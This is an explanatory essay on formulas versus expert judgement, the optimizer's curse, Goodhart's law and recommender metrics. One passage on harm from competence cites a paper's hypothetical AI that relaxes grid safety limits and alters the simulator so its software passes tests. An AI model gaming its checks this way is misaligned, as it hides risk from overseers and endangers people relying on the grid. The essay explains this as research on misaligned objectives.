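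Exact weights matter little because different weighted sums tend to rank people similarly. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Dawes adds that the facts must not be negatively correlated, a condition that matters a good deal for aims with several parts. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.8, the two sums are uncorrelated. So someone who wants two things that rarely come together, such as high returns and safety, cannot choose the weights at random.

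Dawes thought adding up scores could help even when nobody can measure the outcome. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers got the policymakers to name what they cared about, which was stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers made them equal. This identified a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the existing one, and the city adopted it. The equal weights were still a political decision, but the ratings left less to disagree about, because only eight bullets were in serious contention. For each of the rest, another bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm, and better on one.

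### Why the experts lose

A formula can do better than a judge partly because, unlike a person, it gives the same answer every time it receives the same facts. The economist Mullainathan describes this human inconsistency in criminal courts, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge varies from day to day. Psychologists call such variation *noise*.

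Noise makes an expert's verdicts less accurate even when the expert's general approach is sound. Suppose each verdict is the score a sensible policy would give, plus random variation unrelated to the case. If the random part varies as much as the policy's scores do, the verdicts' correlation with the outcome is the policy's correlation divided by √2. A policy with a correlation of 0.50 then produces verdicts with a correlation of only about 0.35.

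Researchers can remove the noise by building a model of the expert. They record an expert's verdicts on many cases, find the weights that best reproduce them, and use those weights in the expert's place. The weights are fitted only to the expert's verdicts, not to the outcomes, yet the model usually predicts the outcomes better than the expert does. In one study this was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists. The Illinois students in the table averaged 0.33, and models of them averaged 0.50.

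The random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, which counts against the idea that experts have excellent principles and merely apply them unevenly. As Dawes reads the evidence, people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors described biopsies from 193 patients and rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but an equation that combined the features the same doctors had noted did predict survival. Dawes's advice was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Polanyi's medical students were presumably learning which variables to look at.

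Judges also seldom find out whether their predictions were right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The participants did as well as the algorithms in a repeat of an earlier experiment, where they learned after each case whether they had been right, but the algorithms predicted better on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people got no immediate feedback. A real judge may wait months to learn whether a released defendant behaved, and never learns what a jailed one would have done.

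### The broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of what a formula can miss. Professor Glotz has gone to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a table of his past behaviour gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But this week he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that should ignore the table. Similarly, a friend choosing the music for dinner might know about the song from the first wedding when the music service does not.

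An engineer could add broken legs to the formula, but there are too many such facts to list, and most are too rare to have statistics of their own. Experts, however, tend to see broken legs too often. Meehl proposed that when a clinician feels that a case is different, someone should write down the forecast and later check how often such feelings were right. If they were right less often than the table, the clinic should ignore them, which is why Meehl ends the book with the words "always the actuary will have the final word".

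Recht objects that this rigs the contest. Suppose that forecasters all see the same record for each person and give a probability p that something will happen. Afterwards y is 1 if it happened and 0 if not, and the penalty is (p − y)². Among people with a given record, let q be the fraction for whom it happened. A forecaster who gives them all the same p has an average penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

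The forecaster can't change the last term, and the other term is smallest when p equals q. The best forecast is therefore the observed frequency, which a good enough table of past cases will supply as long as the future resembles the past. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that once people agree to score forecasts by their average, the score determines the best method.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't fully support Recht's description of statistical rules as more accurate "almost by definition". It shows that there is some formula that no forecaster who sees the same record can beat. Nobody in 1928 could have deduced from it that counting 21 facts would come close to that formula, or that college counsellors would gain nothing from an interview. Those were empirical findings that could have turned out differently. Recht is more persuasive about what happens after a formula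 outperforms a judge. Populations change, and medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well. The people affected by a decision may also care about things the average leaves out.

### When experts overrule the formula

A natural compromise is to let experts overrule a formula's recommendation when they know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this arrangement on bail judges in a large American city. The judges decide who goes free before trial, and they receive as advice an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

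A judge who overrules the algorithm may just be more lenient, so the study compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. The comparison was difficult because nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The economists could therefore estimate the missing outcomes from what happened when more lenient judges released similar people.

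When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They used the recorded facts much as their colleagues did, so their advantage seems to have come from facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

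Other studies mostly agree. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that professionals using an Ontario tool for predicting reoffending changed its risk level in 15.4% of cases, nearly always upwards, and that the changed levels generally predicted less accurately. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overruled a hiring test hired worse employees. As an exception, they cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

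### Bail and omitted payoffs

These results count as failures of judgement only if the judges wanted what the researchers measured. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study of bail, considers this problem. The team drew on 758,027 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. They set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check and worked with the other 555,000 or so. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk judges were meant to consider under state law. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

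The team estimated that using the algorithm could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. These figures come from simulations, and a court that adopted the algorithm might not achieve them, partly because its judges could overrule it.

Kleinberg and colleagues call the things a judge cares about but the predicted outcome leaves out *omitted payoffs*. A judge might accept some missed hearings to avoid jailing people for minor offences, or might worry more about violence than about missed hearings. Such a judge looks like a bad forecaster if only missed hearings are counted.

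Suppose a judge has to release two of four defendants. The judge regards a missed hearing as 10 units of harm. Jailing a defendant usually does 1 unit of harm, but jailing Cara does 4 because she is the only carer of two small children.

| Defendant | Chance of missing court | Harm if jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10% | 1 |
| Ben | 20% | 1 |
| Cara | 30% | 4 |
| Dan | 60% | 1 |

An algorithm that minimises missed hearings releases Adam and Ben. The expected number of missed hearings is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is 3 units of harm. Jailing Cara and Dan adds 5, for a total of 8. The judge releases Adam and Cara instead. The expected number of missed hearings rises to 0.4, or 4 units, but jailing Ben and Dan adds only 2, for a total of 6. Over many such groups, an auditor would find that the judge's defendants missed a third more hearings than the algorithm's, even though the judge's decisions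 caused less total harm by the judge's own standard.

The result depends on how much harm jailing Cara does. Releasing her instead of Ben adds one missed hearing in ten, or 1 unit of harm, so the judge is right only if jailing her does more than 2 units. A formula that included the harm of jail would also release Adam and Cara, and would do so every time, so the example isn't an argument for keeping formulas out of court. The algorithm's objective is misspecified, and either a better objective or a good judge could correct that.

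A careless judge might have made the same choice, so the claim that the judge had a wider aim needs checking. Kleinberg and colleagues tested several of the more likely aims and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted offences by their cost to society. These results make it hard to explain the judges' record by a special concern with violence or race, but they don't rule out a concern with something the courts never recorded, such as who looks after a defendant's children.

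### Experts and recent AI

Meehl limited his claim to questions that have a short list of possible answers and rely on facts a machine could read. He thought open-ended questions still needed a clinician. As Recht points out, language models can now process whole medical records, so machines can read much more than they could in 1954.

Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of the patient, chose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and named the disease. It was right in about 80% of cases, while experienced doctors who attempted some of the same cases averaged 20%. The comparison disadvantaged the doctors, who were generalists and could not look anything up or consult a colleague. Still, it shows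 that a machine can now make open-ended diagnoses, and models have improved since.

Pairing experts with AI has helped less than one might hope. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which seeing an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, unless they also received information about the patient's background.

For forecasts with a few possible answers and a recorded outcome, the evidence still favours the formula, as it did in 1954. An expert who wants to overrule a formula should have a record of doing so successfully, and about one bail judge in ten would meet that standard. The case for the expert is stronger where the formula's score leaves out something that matters, but the expert should be able to name it.

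## Why stronger optimisation can widen the gap

The formulas that beat experts were used for an easier task than a recommender or a trading system performs. Burgess's count ranked only the prisoners who were up for parole, and nobody searched ten million people for the one with the highest count. A score that ranks a short list well can be much less reliable for picking the best option from a huge one. The top-scoring option is sometimes still the best available, though worse than its score suggests, and sometimes worse than what a less extensive search would have found. Mathematical models show which to expect, but only under assumptions that someone has to check.

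### Disappointing winners

Suppose a music service rates three playlists that each have a true value of 0. The ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the service plays whichever playlist has the highest rating. On average, the winner's rating will be about 0.85. No single rating is biased, but a playlist is more likely to win if its error is positive, so the winner usually looks better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it can be substantial. The winner's curse in auctions is similar. When builders compete for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

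The average disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. If the three true values are 1 apart, it falls to 0.54, and the service picks the best playlist 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these disappointment figures in a correction to their simulation, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. When the three playlists are equally good, the disappointment is greatest, but the service loses nothing by its choice.

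Searching more widely makes the disappointment larger. Let the true value V vary from playlist to playlist, following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the error follow the same distribution, independently of V. The proxy is

M = V + error.

The variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of any score, and the winner's value averages 1.09.

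| Playlists compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Value of the best choice with a perfect metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

When the service compares 1,000 playlists instead of 10, the gap between the winner's score and its true value grows from 1.09 to 2.29, but the true value also more than doubles. However many playlists the service compares, the winner has about 71% of the true value that a perfect metric would have found. If searching more has no downside, the service should compare as many playlists as it can, but it should not treat the winning score as the playlist's true value.

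### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every score with Bayes' rule before comparing them. Suppose playlists of this kind have true values with mean μ and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ². If both are normal, the best estimate of a playlist's value is

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (M − μ).

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. In the example it is one half, so a winning score of 4.58 becomes an estimate of 2.29, which is right on average. Smith and Winkler call this adjustment "disciplined skepticism".

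The correction can change which playlist the service should choose when some scores are noisier than others. If all the scores are equally reliable, it changes only the value the service should expect. Suppose an established playlist scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5, and a new one scores 4 with an error variance of 3. If true values have mean 0 and variance 1, the estimates are 3 × 1/1.5 = 2 for the old playlist and 4 × 1/4 = 1 for the new one. A service that ranked playlists by raw score would wrongly pick the new one, and would tend to pick playlists it knew little about.

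The service can estimate μ and τ² from the scores of many playlists together, using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as Smith and Winkler did and Gelman also recommends. If scores have a variance of 2 and repeated ratings suggest that errors account for 1, then real differences between playlists account for the other 1. This method corrects for random error, but not for a metric that consistently leaves out part of what people want.

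### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring results above depend on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. Of the errors at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach 5. Other distributions have *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential. In one such distribution, a power law, the chance of an error of at least x is 1/x³ for x of 1 or more, so 51% of the errors that reach 4 also reach 5.

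Suppose half of all playlists are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = 0. The service considers only playlists above some minimum score. The table shows the share of these that are good, for three kinds of error that are independent of V.

| Minimum score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
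| 101 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A good playlist needs an error of 100 to score 101, and a bad one needs 101. With normal errors, an error of 101 is far rarer than an error of 100, so nearly every playlist that passes is good. With exponential errors, each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor, however large the error already is, so raising the minimum stops helping. With power-law errors, an error of 101 is almost as common as an error of 100, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality. The service would then do best with a minimum of about 2.

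El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved similar results for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average true value of the selected options levels off as selection gets stricter, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, the average rises, then falls back to that of a random choice. They call the law strong when the score and the true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

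The negative correlation is surprising because the errors have nothing to do with the values. It arises because heavy-tailed errors tend to overshoot by more when a larger error is needed. Under the 1/x³ law, errors of at least x average 1.5x. To score at least 10, a bad playlist needs an error of at least 10, so bad playlists that pass score 15 on average. A good playlist needs an error of at least 9, and such errors average 13.5, so good playlists that pass score 14.5 on average. Among playlists that score at least 10, the bad ones therefore score higher on average.

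If a measure's errors are independent of the true values, selecting by that measure cannot make the average outcome worse than picking at random, as the blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out. Further optimisation is then harmful only compared with stopping earlier.

Heavy-tailed errors also do less damage if true values have heavy tails too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when both follow power laws and the values have the heavier tail, very high scores are an excellent guide to true value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, obtained similar results without assuming particular distributions. If independent errors have tails lighter than an exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected value of the selected options rises without limit as the minimum score rises. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the values, the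 expected value returns to the average. The reward models they examined, which predict human ratings of an AI's answers, seemed to have light tails.

The point at which further selection starts to do harm can vary enormously, and it cannot be predicted from the correlation between score and value alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give two examples in which the standard deviation of the errors is only 1/256 of that of the values, so the correlation is above 0.9999. In the first, the values are evenly spread and the errors follow a power law, and further selection starts to hurt when the service takes roughly the top 1 in 256. In the second, the values also follow a power law, with a lighter tail than the errors, and further selection starts to hurt at about the top 1 in 4 million.

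### Errors that depend on quality

The errors in a real metric are unlikely to be independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption for the normal case. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. For a high minimum score m, the average true value of the selected options is approximately

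m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives half the score, as before. The numerator is the covariance between the true value and the proxy, and the denominator is the proxy's variance. So if all the variables are normally distributed and the proxy starts out positively correlated with the true value, harder selection keeps raising the true value.

But among the selected options, the correlation between score and value shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. An engineer who looked only at the top 100 playlists might conclude that the metric had stopped working, even though those playlists were better than any the service had found with less searching.

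If the distributions aren't normal, errors that depend on true value can be disastrous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but worse options have heavier-tailed errors. The highest scores then come from terrible options that happened to get enormous errors, and the average true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stronger. An investor who picks the fund with the highest reported return has a similar problem if some of the funds are frauds, because the funds he most needs to avoid are also the ones whose reported returns may be wildly wrong.

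### What the metric leaves out

Even without random error, a metric can mislead by omitting something that people value. Suppose a subscriber has ten hours a week for music. She spends *a* of those hours on songs she enjoys immediately and *b* on songs that grow on her. The value to her is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The service's objective counts only *a*, and its software starts from *a* = 1.

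| Immediate enjoyment (a) | Songs that grow on her (b) | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |

Each additional hour of immediate enjoyment displaces an hour of the other kind, so it adds value at a rate of 1/a and removes it at a rate of 1/b. Until a reaches 5, the gain is larger than the loss, and the score and the value rise together. Testing the metric in this range would reveal no fault. Beyond 5, every increase in the score makes her worse off, and the value falls without limit as b approaches zero.

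Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine's objective covers only some of them. They assume the following:

- More of any attribute makes the person better off, but also uses up more of some limited resource.
- The objective rises with every attribute it covers, and the machine eventually pushes it as high as it can go.
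- For any standard of acceptability, the states that are both possible and acceptable form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving the world in one direction ends up somewhere either impossible or unacceptable.
- Some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimisation eventually pushes the value the person gets below any chosen level, whichever attributes the objective covers. How low counts as "low enough" depends on that level. The third condition is also necessary, because without it the result would not hold for at least one incomplete objective.

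The third condition holds, for instance, when the attributes contribute separately to value and to cost, the cost of increasing an attribute never approaches zero, and each attribute adds less value for its cost as it grows. It fails for linear trade-offs. If the subscriber's value were a + b, moving an hour from one kind of song to the other would make no difference to her. If it were 2a + b, software that maximised a would also maximise her value.

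The last condition matters just as much. If the service guarantees her at least two hours of songs that grow on her, the software stops at a = 8, where the value is 2.77. This is below the best possible value but above the 2.20 she started with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when an incomplete objective helps. Gains in the score are real gains if the machine leaves the omitted attributes alone. Small enough changes also bring real gains if the objective covers what currently matters most for the resources it uses, and the machine sacrifices other attributes only when this raises the score. At a = 1 the service's objective covers what matters most, since an hour of immediate enjoyment is worth about nine times as much as an hour of the other kind. At a = 5 it no longer does, so successfully optimising a good objective can make it a bad one.

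They illustrate the theorem with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being. Whichever two of these the objective covers, total value eventually falls below its starting level. They chose the value function and the constraint to meet the theorem's conditions, so the example is not evidence about how real recommenders behave.

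The model in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* allows the world to start with spare resources, which a machine could use without hurting anyone. One reader was therefore not quite right to complain that the model leaves no room for improvements that make nothing else worse, such as moving to a bed after sleeping on the floor for no reason. But the model does assume that such opportunities run out, and a system that stops before they do may never cause the harm in the theorem.

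### Harm from competence

An incomplete objective is more dangerous when the AI pursuing it is more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts outages and checks whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI relaxes the limits and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. This reduces the outage count but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. An incompetent AI that made random changes would probably never get them accepted, so the grid would carry on as before.

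According to one theorem, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable machine will do worse than an uninformed one unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In the basic version, knowing how good one outcome is gives the machine no information about any other. A second version allows the machine to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human wishes have more pattern than either version assumes. Someone who objects to a blackout in one town will object to a blackout in the next and, for related reasons, to many other things. The theorem makes the danger precise, but whether real objectives meet its conditions is an open question.

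The same paper contains a more encouraging result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. However little information an objective is allowed to contain, there is some objective and some level of optimisation pressure that together do better than having no information. This holds provided that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that level in practice.

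### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, each a way that optimisation can spoil a metric. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. For example, a firm that hires the applicant with the best test result is selecting partly for luck on the day. This variant includes the optimiser's curse and the results on heavy tails when errors are independent of quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

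*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values. Near the ground, winds are generally stronger higher up, so an engineer could use height as a proxy for wind speed. Above the atmospheric boundary layer, which is roughly the lowest kilometre, the relationship changes, and greater height may no longer mean stronger wind. The subscriber's ten hours are another example, because more immediate enjoyment goes with more value only up to five hours.

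These two variants can arise merely from picking among existing options. In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the metric changes the relationship that made it useful. Suppose a company measures wind speeds accurately across a region and puts all its windmills in the windiest valley. The windmills slow the wind, so the later ones produce less than the company predicted from its measurements. Data from before the first windmill would not have shown this directly, because no windmill had yet slowed the wind.

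*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Before the reward, a dead cobra was good evidence that there was one fewer cobra alive. Manheim and Garrabrant add that other people can cause any of the earlier variants, for instance by steering the authorities towards cases where the metric is already unreliable.

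The variants often occur together, but they need different responses. Although shrinking the scores with Bayes' rule corrects for lucky errors, it would not have stopped people from breeding cobras. An experiment with a few windmills would show how they affect the wind, but a small trial would show less about people who wait for the full programme before they start to cheat.

### When maximising the best guess is right

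An optimiser making the best decision available can look as though it is exploiting a flawed metric. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that does not know whether its reward comes from standing on a left-hand square or a right-hand one, and can never find out. If the left is slightly more likely, the robot should go there and stay. Switching between the squares would take both possibilities into account, but it would lower the robot's expected reward.

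Suppose a service must choose twenty songs for a listener who likes either jazz or folk but not both. It estimates a 60% chance that she likes jazz, and it cannot ask her. If each song she likes is worth 1 and each song she dislikes is worth 0, twenty jazz songs have an expected value of 12, and ten of each have an expected value of 10. The all-jazz playlist is better, even though there is a 40% chance that she will hate all of it.

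This changes if each extra song she likes is worth less to her than the last. Suppose n songs that she likes are worth √n. Twenty jazz songs then have an expected value of 0.6 × √20, or 2.68. Ten of each have an expected value of 3.16, and the best mixture, fourteen jazz and six folk, has 3.22. Armstrong thinks much of the fear of Goodhart's law comes from knowing that human wishes have diminishing returns, while machines' objectives often do not.

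*When Goodharting is optimal* gives four conditions under which people need not worry unduly. First, the machine should weigh all the candidate objectives by their probabilities instead of pursuing only the likeliest. Second, what people really want should be among the candidates, and the machine should not treat it as less likely because it is complicated. Third, the candidates should be on comparable scales, so that one that is easy to satisfy in huge amounts does not crowd out the rest. Fourth, the machine should allow for diminishing returns wherever people's wishes have them. Armstrong expects the second condition to be the hardest to ensure, and either McDowell's or Polanyi's view of what people can put into words supports this.

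Another of Armstrong's posts, *All I know is Goodhart*, argues that a mismatch between proxy and aim does not show that maximising the proxy is bad. Suppose a machine's objective counts the pieces of metal it produces. If its owner wants proper nails, it may produce a lot of scrap. But if the owner's true utility were twice the number of pieces minus the number of proper nails, the machine would do even better than its score indicated. People dismiss the second possibility because nobody wants that. Their expectation of harm therefore depends on what they know about human wishes, not on Goodhart's law alone.

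### When a proxy is safe

Stronger optimisation can improve results, although Strathern's slogan has encouraged the belief that it always makes them worse. In the playlist example with normal errors, comparing 1,000 playlists gives twice the value of comparing ten. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the known mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful or stronger optimisation always counterproductive. The mechanisms do show that a correlation in ordinary data is weak evidence about what will happen under heavy optimisation.

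One simple guarantee holds at any level of optimisation pressure, whatever the distributions and however the errors depend on quality. Suppose the score of every available option is within e of its true value. Let "chosen" be the option with the highest score and "best" the option with the highest true value. Then

V(chosen) ≥ M(chosen) − e ≥ M(best) − e ≥ V(best) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on errors, and the middle one holds because no option scores higher than the chosen one. If a service's predictions are never wrong by more than half a star, the film it picks is at most one star worse than the best film it has. The limit must hold for every available option, not just on average, which is a demanding condition. A system that can only choose from a catalogue of 5,000 films may well satisfy it, but one that can generate new films, or change its viewers' tastes, has many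 more options, and the metric may be badly wrong about at least one of them.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, think this makes harm the plausible default for general-purpose AI. Such systems have aims too complicated for anyone to write down, so nobody can measure how far the objective departs from the aim or predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. The paper concludes that developers need a limit on optimisation. The uncertainty is real, but the claim that harm is therefore the default needs more support. The tail results the paper relies on cover particular families of distributions, as it acknowledges, and include cases in which harder optimisation keeps helping.

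The aim itself can sometimes be measured. A lender eventually learns who repaid, and a music service can ask a sample of subscribers whether they are glad they listened. Either could increase the optimisation in stages and check after each one whether the true results were still improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly recommends testing proxies under the selection pressure they will face in use. The check works less well when the harm takes years to appear, or when a single increase in optimisation is enough to cause it.

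## How recommenders infer what people want from what they do

A music service could ask its subscribers whether they were glad they listened, but most would not reply, and it already has a record of every song they played or skipped. Recommenders therefore work mainly from *engagement*, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. Their designers assume that people mostly choose what they want, so that behaviour shows a *revealed preference*. What people say they want when asked is a *stated preference*. When the two differ, a system trained on behaviour recommends according to the revealed preference.

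### From candidates to a sorted feed

When someone opens a social media app, its software first collects candidates, perhaps a thousand recent posts from accounts she follows and accounts that similar people like. For each post, a model predicts the probability that she will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It learned to do this from logs of what people did with earlier posts. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

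score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

A weight can be negative, such as the one on the probability that a user will hide the post. In the invented figures below, likes have a weight of 1 and shares a weight of 3, and only the weight on replies changes.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score if a reply counts 2 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
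| A recipe | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| A political insult | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 1.11 |

The insult moves from last place to first, which it reaches once the weight on replies is slightly above 3. The predictions are the same in both columns and could be perfectly accurate. It would be misspecification if an engineer raised the weight on replies because a conversation seems worth more than a like, without noticing that people often reply to posts that annoy them. The engineer cannot determine how many likes a reply is worth from logs of likes and replies alone, and needs other evidence of what readers value.

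### The most accurate model loses a live test

Engineers usually test a new model offline first, by hiding the most recent part of the logs and checking how well the model predicts it. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compares offline and live tests of three models on ARD Mediathek, the video service of Germany's largest public broadcaster. The simplest, a nearest-neighbour method, recommends programmes whose audiences overlap with those of programmes the viewer has already watched. A matrix factorisation model describes each viewer and each programme with 600 numbers and recommends the programmes whose numbers best match the viewer's. The most elaborate, a neural network, learns to fill in missing parts of viewing histories.

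In offline tests, the neural network did best, by about 5% on a measure that gives more credit for correct predictions near the top of the list. The team then randomly assigned each of 109,318 registered users to one of the three models, a list of highlights chosen by editors, or a random selection. For two weeks in spring 2025, the team recorded what users clicked and how much of each programme they watched.

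| Recommendations | Offline accuracy | Share clicked | Share of programme watched | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.099 | 3.60% | 44.7% | 3 h 50 min |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.095 | 3.60% | 45.3% | 47 min |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.094 | 3.87% | 49.7% | 14 min |
| Editors' list | – | 1.20% | 32.7% | – |
| Random | – | 0.95% | 36.8% | – |

The differences in clicks between the three models could be due to chance. But viewers watched significantly more of the programmes that the nearest-neighbour method recommended, although the effect was modest.

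A likely reason is that the logs only record what people watched when other systems and editors were filling the front page. In offline tests, a model gets full credit for predicting that a viewer would watch a hit, even if she would have found it anyway, and none for suggesting a programme she would have loved but never came across. The neural network drew 84% of its recommendations from the most popular 2% of programmes, compared with 79% for the nearest-neighbour method.

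Offline tests still have some use. The three models scored almost the same offline, and all of them got about four times as many clicks as random recommendations. They also easily beat the editors, but that comparison was less fair than the ones Meehl collected, because the editors' list stayed the same for two weeks and wasn't personalised.

### Clicks without interest

A live test is closer to the aim than an offline one, but it still measures behaviour. If someone opens a recommended video, watches for a while and realises that it is not what she wanted, most systems count the click as a success. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, distinguish two states that such logs miss. In *hesitation*, a person is unsure whether something interests her and has to think about it. In *tolerance*, curiosity draws her into content she does not want, and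 she carries on for a time after realising this.

The researchers surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864. They described concrete situations, such as clicking on a product without buying it or speeding through a video, to avoid suggesting the labels "hesitation" and "tolerance" to people. Nearly everyone had experienced hesitation, and people reported that tolerance wasted their time, frustrated them and made them trust the recommendations less.

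In logs from shopping and short-video platforms, users with more signs of tolerance were also less active. This alone does not prove that unwanted content drives people away, since someone who is already tired of an app may browse it half-heartedly. Zou and colleagues got better evidence from a live test on a video platform with millions of users. When they trained the software to treat signs of tolerance differently from signs of interest, next-day retention (how many users return the following day) rose by up to 0.67%. That is a worthwhile gain for a large platform, but it is weaker evidence that users benefited because, as the team acknowledges, people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

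Many platforms use finer signals than clicks. They may count only the clicks that lead to long viewing, measure what share of a video people finish, or treat a quick skip as a bad sign. These signals filter out some clicks that were accidental or led to disappointment, but they would not show that someone who watched a video to the end later regretted staying up to watch it.

### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

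*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when a platform misreads its users. It starts with a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. Her host, meaning well, infers that she wants more and refills it. She finishes that too, though she was hoping he would take the bowl away. The same inference would have done no harm if she had been eating salad.

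In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user, who views items one after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The model has four parameters:

- **p**, the *moreishness* of the content, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- **q**, its *span*, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
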